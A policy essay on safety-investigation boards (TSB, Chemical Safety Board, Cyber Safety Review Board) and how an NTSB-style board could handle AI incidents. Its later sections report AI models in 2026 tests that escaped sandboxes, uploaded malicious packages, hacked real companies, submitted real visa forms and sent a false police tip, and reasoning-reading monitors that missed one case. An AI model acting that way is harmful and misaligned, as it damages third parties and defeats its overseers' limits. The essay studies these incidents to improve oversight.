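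Still, the department evidently cared about getting off the list. Transport Canada's *TSB WATCHLIST* (2021), a set of suggested answers for a parliamentary hearing, includes a line for the minister saying he was pleased that the board had recognized the department's work by removing the issue. The entry had named one recipient and a countable backlog, so the department could be embarrassed by it and get credit for fixing it. Few headings on the NTSB's list had either feature. No independent body appears to have evaluated the Watchlist as GAO evaluated the NTSB's list.

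### The Chemical Safety Board's priority list

Congress created the Chemical Safety Board in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, and it began work in 1998. It can subpoena witnesses and documents. The two regulators it most often needs to persuade, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, must by law reply in writing to its recommendations within 180 days. The board therefore has nearly all the formal powers the NTSB has, but it is much smaller, with 42 professional staff and a budget of $14.4 million in the 2025 fiscal year.

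The U.S. Chemical Safety Board copied the NTSB's list, including the name. *Most Wanted Chemical Safety Improvements Program* (2012), an internal order, provided for a yearly vote, publicity and testimony, and for individual board members to lead on particular issues. Members were to consider the size of the risk, past and potential losses, public concern, and the chance that advocacy would help.

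The board chose its first item on July 25, 2013. It asked OSHA for a national standard on combustible dust, fine particles of materials such as sugar, grain or wood that can explode when suspended in air. At the same meeting, members voted that OSHA's responses to seven older recommendations were unacceptable (U.S. Chemical Safety Board, 2013). OSHA had started work on a dust rule in 2009, after an explosion at the Imperial Sugar refinery near Savannah killed 14 people. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Board* (2013) noted that the vote had no legal force but was meant to pressure OSHA.

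The dust standard was a good test of advocacy because it was a single request to a single regulator, which had already begun the work and had a recent disaster to justify it. But more than 12 years later, OSHA had no general dust standard and was not writing one, according to Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board Renews Call for OSHA Standard on Combustible Dust* (2026). The 2009 effort had evidently lapsed. In the meantime, a dust explosion at a corn mill in Cambria, Wisconsin, killed five workers in May 2017.

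The board's second priority, which is still on the list, was to modernize the rules on process safety management, the system that plants handling dangerous chemicals use to prevent fires, explosions and leaks. ISHN reported that OSHA and the Environmental Protection Agency had left many of the board's recommendations on those rules unfinished over two decades.

In March 2017 the board renamed the list "Drivers of Critical Chemical Safety Change", according to Wenzel (2017), in *Board Action Report*. The new name is unlikely to have helped with reporters. The revised order also let the board move an unresolved item to a lower tier when the opportunities for change shrank, and bring it back if they improved. Dust was still on the list after the change, as AIHA's *CSB* shows, but it was not one of the five headings the board adopted in March 2023, which Bouziane (2023), in *Board Action Report*,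 recorded:

- process safety management
- the Environmental Protection Agency's risk management program
- inherently safer design
- emergency preparedness
- reactive hazards

The Chemical Safety Board can set aside an issue that is not making progress, whereas the Canadian board keeps an issue listed until someone fixes it. Both approaches are defensible. A small agency should not use its few speeches on a regulator that refuses to act, but if it drops the issue quietly, the regulator faces no consequences for refusing. The Chemical Safety Board has not dropped dust entirely. In February 2026 it released a video on the Wisconsin explosion that repeated the request.

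The board voted in February 2025 to continue its list. *Board Action Report* (Messer, 2026) records a vote on February 13, 2026, to keep it for another year and add contractor safety under process safety management.

There are no good figures on what the list has achieved. The 2017 order required staff to assess the effects of the board's advocacy, but the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Performance and Accountability Report* (2026) measures advocacy by the number of products and events. In the 2025 fiscal year, members and staff took part in 31 conferences and other events, and the board released six videos that have drawn more than 2.3 million views. The videos may well do more for safety than the list, because plant engineers can learn from them without waiting for OSHA.

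The same report says the Chemical Safety Board had "successfully closed" 902 of its 1,025 recommendations, or 88 percent. By August 2026 its website showed 927 of 1,054 closed, also 88 percent. Neither source separates acceptable closures from unacceptable ones, so the figure is not comparable with the NTSB's 82 percent, which counts only recommendations that recipients carried out. Only a vote of the board's members can close a recommendation, and the board publishes the status of each one, so a researcher could count how many closures were acceptable.

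President Trump's White House also asked Congress to eliminate the board in five consecutive budget requests starting in 2017, according to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding*. Congress refused each time, and in January 2026 it approved $14 million by 397 votes to 28 in the House and 82 to 15 in the Senate. The president cannot abolish the board alone because it exists by statute, as Chemical Facility Security News' *CSB and the 119th Congress* (2025) explains. But the White House proposed eliminating it again in the next budget. OPB (2026) reported in May that the board's money could run out before it finished investigating a tank rupture that had just killed 11 people at a paper mill in Longview, Washington.

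Vacancies may be the more serious threat. Only two of the five seats are filled, and both members' terms expire in February 2027 (Safety+Health's *Inspector general says vacant seats may hinder Chemical Safety Board's effectiveness*). Both must now agree before the board can act. If only one remained, that member could approve a budget but not an investigation report or a safety recommendation, according to an inspector general's report that AIHA (2026) summarized. A president who cannot abolish such a board can therefore stop most of its work by not nominating new members.

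### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The Cyber Safety Review Board had a much weaker legal basis. President Biden ordered its creation in Executive Order 14028 in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security set it up in February 2022. The department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) managed and paid for it, according to MeriTalk. Its part-time members came from government and private companies. It was an advisory committee, so it could not compel anyone to provide evidence, and nobody had to respond to its recommendations.

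Jeff Greene led the White House team that drafted the order, and he later joined the board. Greene (2025) describes three completed reviews in *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* The first covered a flaw in Log4j, which is widely used software, and the second covered the hacking group Lapsus$. The third, on an intrusion at Microsoft, established the board's reputation.

In May and June 2023, hackers whom investigators linked to the Chinese government read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organizations. The victims included the U.S. commerce secretary and the ambassador to China, and the hackers took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. They had obtained a signing key, the secret code Microsoft used to issue digital passes proving a user had logged in. Anyone with the key could forge passes. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and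 meant to retire it in March 2021, but it was still valid in 2023, and a separate flaw made it also work on government and business accounts.

The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the break-in, using an alert it had built on a type of activity log available only to customers who paid for a premium license. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. The board asked the company's chief executive and directors to publish a plan with deadlines for security reforms, and to consider delaying new cloud features until the company had made substantial security improvements. It also asked all cloud companies to provide basic activity logs at no extra charge.

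The board did all this without a subpoena. It interviewed 20 organizations and thanked Microsoft for its full cooperation. It also got the company to correct the public record. In September 2023 Microsoft had said in a blog post that the key had probably leaked in a "crash dump", a copy of a failed program's memory. The company later realized it had found no crash dump containing the key, and told the board so in November. But it didn't correct the post until March 12, 2024, after the board had asked several times about its plans to do so.

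That episode also suggests how much a board can learn by asking questions without a subpoena. Customers had a wrong explanation of how the key had been stolen for six months. When the board asked in writing about a correction, Microsoft replied that describing its deliberations would reveal privileged legal advice. A subpoena would probably not have overcome that objection, and it could not have produced the missing logs that might have shown how the hackers got the key. A subpoena would have been more useful with a company that refused to talk at all.

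Microsoft responded quickly and publicly. Satya Nadella, its chairman and chief executive, told all employees to "Do Security" if they had to choose between security and another priority. Greene credits the board with moving one of the world's most valuable companies to dramatic action, but he is not a neutral judge, because he helped create the board and advised its chair during the review. Robert Joyce, another member, also praised the company's work and pointed to its Secure Future Initiative (Joyce, 2024, *Cyber Safety Review Board*). But Microsoft had started that program in November 2023, months before the board reported, so the intrusion and the criticism that followed must explain part of the response. The board does not seem to have published a record of which recommendations Microsoft or the other cloud companies carried out.

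Microsoft also had unusual reasons to cooperate. The government was both a victim of the intrusion and a major customer, and other customers were reading the same report. A company with less to lose might refuse, especially after seeing how harshly the board criticized Microsoft despite its help. Greene wants the board to have limited subpoena power, perhaps subject to approval by outside officials, and expects the board would rarely need to use it.

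He considers the board's ties to CISA perhaps the biggest mistake in its design. Companies call CISA for help during an attack. In late 2024, the board was starting its fourth review, on Chinese intrusions into U.S. telecommunications networks, and some victims worried that CISA would pass what they told it to the board. Greene, then a senior CISA official, spent weeks assuring them that it would not. He found that companies were more comfortable talking to criminal investigators and intelligence agencies than to CISA. The NTSB avoids most of this problem because it does not belong to the department that regulates or assists the companies it investigates.

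The board drew members from industry, which brought expertise but also conflicts of interest. Members often had to step aside from a review because of their connections to the companies involved, and the board could not easily add voting members to replace them. Greene suggests letting the board appoint temporary voting members.

The Cyber Safety Review Board never finished its fourth review. In the first week of the second Trump administration, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including this board, as Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025) reported. The department's memo gave the reason as "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*. The administration shut down the cyber board with that memo alone, although five budget requests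 had failed to shut down the Chemical Safety Board.

Four Democratic senators asked the department in May 2025 to re-establish the board (Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Call on DHS to Prioritize Cybersecurity* (2025)). Biden's executive order was still in force in September 2025, but the Trump administration had not appointed new members and does not appear to have done so by late 2026. It could revive the board simply by appointing members, but the next administration could dismiss them just as easily.

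## How the method would work for an AI safety board

A bipartisan bill from November 2026 would create a review board for both cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). This board could succeed the Cyber Safety Review Board, with a wider remit. The bill is one of several proposals for something like an AI safety board, an independent body that would investigate AI incidents and recommend fixes but could not order anyone to make them.

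### Who would investigate, and with what powers

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board modeled on the NTSB. It would investigate failures and recommend remedies. To do this it would need an audit trail, which he compared to a flight recorder for every algorithm. According to GeekWire, he conceded that the board might instead be a "SWAT team" of experts who join other agencies' investigations, in fields from health care to financial markets. A team would be cheaper, but it could work only where another agency was already investigating. The best-known incidents of 2026 happened in AI companies' own tests, which no agency had the job of investigating.

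*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a government agency that could demand all the information it needed to find an incident's root cause and require AI providers to carry out any security changes it recommended. The paper cites the NTSB as a precedent, but the NTSB can only demand information and can't require anyone to adopt its recommendations.

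More proposals followed in the summer of 2026, after AI models broke into several real companies. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) reported experts' calls for a new federal investigative agency. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September brief from an AI governance think tank, recommends independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses, rules on what data developers must preserve, and follow-up to make sure they fix what failed. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, with employee-level access and the right to publish. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that companies would accept these evaluators voluntarily, by contract.

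Bills in Congress rely on reporting and audits. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, the Great American AI Act would require developers of the most advanced models to report accidents to a Commerce Department center, which would also license auditors. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, would set up federal oversight of such developers and give them 72 hours to report a critical incident, down from 15 days in the earlier bill.

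| Proposal | Who would run it | What it could compel | Who would have to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Algorithms Safety Board | An NTSB-style board, or experts attached to other agencies | Audit trails, if a law required them | It would recommend remedies |
| 2025 incident regime | A government agency | Any information needed to find the cause | AI providers, which must make the changes |
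| GovAI brief | Independent investigators, under a reporting law | Reports and preserved data, including on near misses | Developers, which must plan fixes and face follow-up |
| Amodei's evaluators | Outsiders working inside each company | Nothing by law | Nobody by law |
| Great American AI Act | A Commerce Department center and its licensed auditors | Accident reports and audits | Developers, with penalties of $1 million per violation |

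The proposals differ most on whether the body that investigates an incident should also have the power to impose its recommendations. *Beyond Training* (2026) uses the example of aviation to argue that operators, regulators and investigators should be separate institutions, because otherwise operators tend to suppress incident reports or regulators tend to politicize them. An agency that can impose its own recommendations will also find it awkward to report later that one was a mistake.

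### Arguments against a board

One objection is that AI incidents have no agreed definition. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) found no standard definitions, report formats or incentives for disclosure, and the existing public databases are voluntary and define incidents differently.

The U.S. government has since filled part of this gap. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, defines a "control incident" as an event in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. An AI agent is a system that takes actions on its own toward a goal. The definition excludes events in which an attacker tricked the agent into misbehaving. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

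People could still disagree about what the definition covers. In a test, one of Anthropic's Claude models was told to attack a fictional company and attacked a real one with the same name. Nobody had told it which systems were off limits, so it arguably followed instructions. The guidance probably covers the case because it includes "implicit" limits, but it leaves a system for scoring severity to future work. These gaps matter less for a board than for a reporting law. A board can choose which cases to investigate, as the NTSB does with road accidents, but a company subject to a reporting law needs to know exactly which incidents it must report.

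Companies also worry about trade secrets and lawsuits. The Washington Examiner reported that industry has already complained about the Great American AI Act's data-sharing rules. Hoefer (2026) notes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that engineers can learn from a candid report what failed, but plaintiffs and prosecutors can also learn from it what the company knew and when.

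The NTSB's statute deals with both problems. Section 1114 of Title 49 lets the agency publish a trade secret to protect health and safety, normally after the owner has had a chance to comment. Section 1154 bars people suing for damages from using the Board's accident report as evidence, though they can still prove the same facts with other evidence. Congress could copy both provisions. GovAI suggests going further by piloting legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.

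Capture is harder to prevent. Few people outside the leading companies understand their systems well, so a board would probably hire from those companies or depend on them for expertise. The Cyber Safety Review Board's members often had to step aside because of such ties. The FRONTIER Act tries to prevent the capture of auditors by having GAO report every year on their independence from the companies they audit.

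The opposite danger is that the president could control the board. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) argues for independent standard-setting and auditing instead of a regulator run from the White House. Fixed terms for members would make a board somewhat safer, but the president removed an NTSB member early in 2025, and the department in charge of the cyber board dismissed all its members at once.

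Others think a regulator should come first. In September 2026 a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation, Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute asked the Senate for binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits (ARI, 2026). The coalition argues that voluntary transparency will keep falling short without them. U.S. aviation history fits this view, since the FAA is older than the NTSB and the NTSB has always had a regulator to address. The NTSB's record also supports it. After the NTSB had asked for positive train control for 38 years, railroads installed it because a law required them to.

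This is a strong argument that a board would not be enough, but a weaker one for waiting, because a future regulator can learn from investigations which rules it needs. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) proposes a bipartisan commission to work out the government's role, citing the one that followed the September 11 attacks. A commission could design both the board and the regulator, but it could investigate later incidents only if Congress kept renewing it.

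### Is there a steady supply of incidents?

The NTSB's method starts with the many accidents the agency investigates each year. In 2026, AI had its first well-documented series of cases in which models entered real systems during tests.

On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. This prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three incidents within two days, told its evaluation partner and the victims it could reach on July 27, and published an account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), on July 30.

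The models were doing "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which they had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret. Their instructions stated that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. One model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. The model used credentials from one of those systems to get into a security company's infrastructure.

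Meta and Google later confirmed intrusions by their own models, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and the Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). On August 4, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that a Claude model had taken unauthorized actions online during the institute's cybersecurity testing, after the institute had deliberately given it internet access (Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026)).

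Other incidents were closer to clerical errors. Hoefer describes a Claude model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a U.S. visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form and submitted 20 incomplete applications in May and August. Another Claude model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, and Anthropic did not detect it until late September.

There are probably enough incidents for a small board, but it can't count on hearing about them. The NTSB usually learns of an airliner crash within hours, but the two organizations that Anthropic first managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic's first search also missed a fourth case, from January, which the company found in August while collecting records for outside investigators. It then searched far more widely, through about 481 million transcripts of what its models did, and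 found nothing else as serious (Anthropic). The number of known incidents therefore depends heavily on how hard each company looks, and a company that reports none may be safer than its rivals or may not have checked.

The reporting laws in force do not solve this. GovAI notes that California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the threshold in their state's law. As enacted in 2025, that law covers a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI notified EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), providers of AI systems must investigate incidents themselves and are not specifically required to report the results. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) observes that Britain has no effective reporting system.

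More U.S. rules may follow. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, lists frontier AI laws or bills in California, New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the confidential reporting provisions in the Great American AI Act are similar to those in state laws. Confidential reports would help a safety board only if the law let the board read them.

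In October 2026 a White House task force said developers must disclose incidents immediately and put a senior Pentagon official in charge of designing the process. That may bring in more reports, but the same government also decides how to treat the companies that file them. For now, members of Congress do much of the public questioning. Senators of both parties sent OpenAI separate demands for information after the Hugging Face breach (ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026)), but they don't have a technical staff to inspect the systems.

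### Can the board see the evidence?

AI incidents can leave unusually complete records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) says investigators need logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. Anthropic had transcripts of every action its models took and the reasoning they wrote down, which is more than any cockpit recorder captures.

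But the transcripts alone were misleading. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment (how well a model's behavior matches what its developers intend). The models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation, and the company thought they believed it.

Anthropic then in effect replayed the accident by restarting the models from chosen points in the transcripts and changing the evidence in front of them. Claude Mythos 5, the model that had uploaded the malicious package, still took offensive actions when it was given clearer evidence that it was on the real internet. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In September Anthropic concluded that the incidents did involve misalignment, specifically biased reasoning and recklessness. An outside investigator who had only the logs could easily have stopped at the July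 explanation. A board would therefore need access to the exact version of the model involved, and companies would have to keep that version.

The board would also need its own tools. Anthropic used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that its wider search had flagged. When it tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to classify it as causing no real harm. A board that relied on the company's software could miss incidents for the same reason.

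Anthropic has given broad access to one independent organization, METR, which evaluates AI systems. Their agreement covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic employees share confidential information. The investigation runs for eight weeks at first, and both sides must agree to extend it. Anthropic says METR can have as much time as it needs, but Anthropic could legally refuse an extension, whereas an airline cannot end an NTSB investigation.

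Investigators with access to internal data may also be unable to publish it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data to estimate that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. Readers therefore can't check most of the reasoning behind METR's conclusion.

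That concern may be legitimate, since a safety board should not publish a guide to building stronger models faster, but it applies less to most incident reports. A company reveals little by explaining that a test machine was connected to the internet, and Anthropic released the Mythos 5 transcript itself. The NTSB's advocacy depends on safety groups, reporters and legislators being able to repeat its findings with confidence. An AI board should therefore make the final decision about redactions itself, after hearing the company's objections, and state what kind of evidence it withheld.

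No existing public body has quite these powers. The EU's scientific panel of independent experts can raise concerns about general-purpose models but cannot compel access or require action on its findings, according to *The Law of Stop*. Connecticut will let up to five approved organizations assess AI models in a pilot from 2027 to 2030. The UK institute tests models before release if companies let it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes that no rule requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public when a company declines. The institute also ran the test behind the August 4 incident, so it would be a poor choice to investigate that incident.

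### Who would receive the recommendations?

The NTSB has sent recommendations to more than two thousand recipients, but an AI board would send most of its to a handful of companies and the firms that build tests for them. A small staff could know every recipient well and check each reply thoroughly. But a single refusal would matter much more than a refusal by one airline, because one company may run a large share of the riskiest tests.

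Companies and other nonfederal recipients satisfied the NTSB far more often than the FAA did, but the NTSB mostly asked them for easier things. An AI safety board would therefore not necessarily gain by sending its recommendations mainly to companies. An AI company will probably agree to check a network connection after an embarrassing intrusion. It is much less likely to delay a new model by three months because a board recommended it, especially if its competitors do not have to wait.

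The board would want to address requests of that kind to a regulator, but the United States has no ordinary one for frontier AI. A June 2026 executive order set out a "voluntary framework" that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. But that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. The government can evidently force a company to act, but it has no published procedure for a board to request such action and expect a reasoned answer.

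Congress could provide one. In November 2026, 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, founded a caucus on AI safety, citing the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents (Smalley, 2026, in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). The caucus plans to have developers, independent experts and officials brief lawmakers after security incidents. A board's investigators would be useful witnesses there, much as NTSB officials were in Utah, although a caucus cannot pass a law by itself.

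### Is a two-year list too slow?

If the Board had adopted a two-year list in January 2025, the list would still be in force in December 2026, even though the Board would have chosen its headings a year before the earliest of Anthropic's known intrusions. The companies' understanding changed even faster, with Anthropic revising its explanation of the incidents in about six weeks.

The models also change. In a simulated version of the PyPI scenario, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80 percent of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 were willing to roughly 30 percent of the time. Because every new model has to go through some kind of test, a recommendation about how companies isolate their tests would last longer than one about how Mythos 5 reasons, which could be out of date before the company replied.

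This suggests giving each recommendation its own deadline, letting the board change the list at any time, as Canada's board now can, and keeping a dated record of every change. Some requests would still take years. A board that wanted Congress to require independent investigations would have to keep asking through several generations of models, and a list that changed to follow the latest incident would be badly suited to that.

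### An invented recommendation

A made-up example shows how the parts would fit together. No board has issued the following recommendation.

> To Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Irregular: Before every cybersecurity test that is meant to run offline, have someone who did not build the test environment try to reach the internet from each machine in it. Do not start the test if any attempt succeeds. Keep the results for two years.

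Irregular is the evaluation firm whose test environments were involved in Anthropic's incidents. The board would also ask NIST to add the check to the federal guidance, which already recommends restricting agents' network access to an approved list where possible and routing it through a monitored gateway.

The evidence for the recommendation is good. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the machines were online, and Anthropic wrote that carefully checking internet access paths beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner. But a company could comply fully and still have a model break out. The check would not have stopped OpenAI's models, which got out through an unknown flaw in an environment that had no open connection, and it would not apply to the British test, where the internet access was intentional.

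Under the NTSB's 2019 scoring formula, with its threshold of 30 points, plausible scores would be:

| Criterion | Points (1–5) | Weighted | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential risk | 2 | 8 | Real intrusions, but no reported injuries |
| Likelihood of success | 5 | 10 | The check is cheap, and companies are already tightening their tests |
| External support | 4 | 8 | Federal guidance recommends similar controls |
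| Open recommendations | 1 | 1 | Only one on the subject |
| Total | | 27 | Three points short of the threshold |

A risk score of 3 would raise the total to 31, enough for the list. The NTSB can estimate next year's road deaths from last year's, but past harm is a poor guide to what a more capable model could do with the same open connection. An AI board would therefore know least about the risk score, which affects the total most. The high score for likelihood of success also doesn't show that listing the recommendation would make a difference, because companies might have run the check anyway.

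Suppose Company A agrees and replies within 30 days with a written procedure. The board would rate this "Open—Acceptable Response". It should not close the recommendation based on a letter alone, because the companies in the real case were sincerely wrong about their own machines. The board's staff would ask for the records of recent checks and repeat a few of the checks themselves. If the results confirmed the records, the board could vote for "Closed—Acceptable Action" after perhaps three months. De Havilland Canada's manual changes took two and a half years to reach that status.

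Company B refuses, saying that an offline test can't show what a model would do on the real internet and that the design of its test systems is confidential. The first point has some merit. Anthropic called for a broader discussion of how to weigh the realism of internet access against the risk. The board could offer to accept live tests that go through a monitored gateway to a short list of approved sites. If Company B did that, the board would close the recommendation as "Acceptable Alternate Action".

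If Company B still refused, the recommendation's status would become "Open—Unacceptable Response", and the board would step up its advocacy. It could publish the exchange, testify about it, and ask government customers to make the check a condition of their contracts. Evaluation firms might be the most useful allies. One partner built all the tests in Anthropic's four incidents, so a firm in that position could protect several clients by refusing to start a test that fails the check. That would not help if Company B built its own tests. Once the deadline passed, the board would close the recommendation as unacceptable, and Company B could continue without the check.

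### Comparing the designs

Congress could give a board several tools short of the power to issue orders. They would have little effect on Company A, and some would affect Company B more than others.

| Design choice | Effect on Company B | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to reply | It must give reasons that others can examine | A vague reply could satisfy the law |
| Deadline | It can't delay the argument indefinitely | Missing it may cost nothing |
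| Public status | Customers, insurers and legislators learn of the refusal | A notice could point attackers to a weak system |
| Short list | The refusal gets repeated publicity | Reporters may lose interest |

A duty to reply looks the most valuable of the four, because anyone who refuses a recommendation must give reasons, which the board can then answer. For AI, the duty would have to cover companies. The NTSB's provision binds only the Secretary of Transportation, and because AI has no regulator, copying it would leave most recommendations without a required reply. The law should also require specifics, such as whether the company will act, by what date, and what evidence supports any refusal. Even so, a duty to reply does not guarantee action, as the Chemical Safety Board's long wait for a combustible dust standard shows.

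The deadline for replying to a recommendation should depend on how much work the recommendation requires. The NTSB's 30-day period for urgent recommendations is long enough for a company to answer a request to check a network connection, but a company would need longer to answer a request to redesign how it trains its models. A modest fine for failing to reply at all would give companies a reason to meet the deadline without letting the board dictate the remedy.

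Publishing the status of each recommendation would take very little work and would let outsiders check the board as well as the companies. For security problems, the board could withhold technical details until the company had time to fix them, but still publish the date of the recommendation and whether a reply was overdue. It should publish separate results for each company, because a statement that four of five had complied would hide which one had not.

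A short list would probably be the least useful part of the method at first. The NTSB needed one because it had far too many open recommendations to publicize them all, but an AI board with 20 open recommendations to six recipients could fit them all on one page, with their deadlines and replies.
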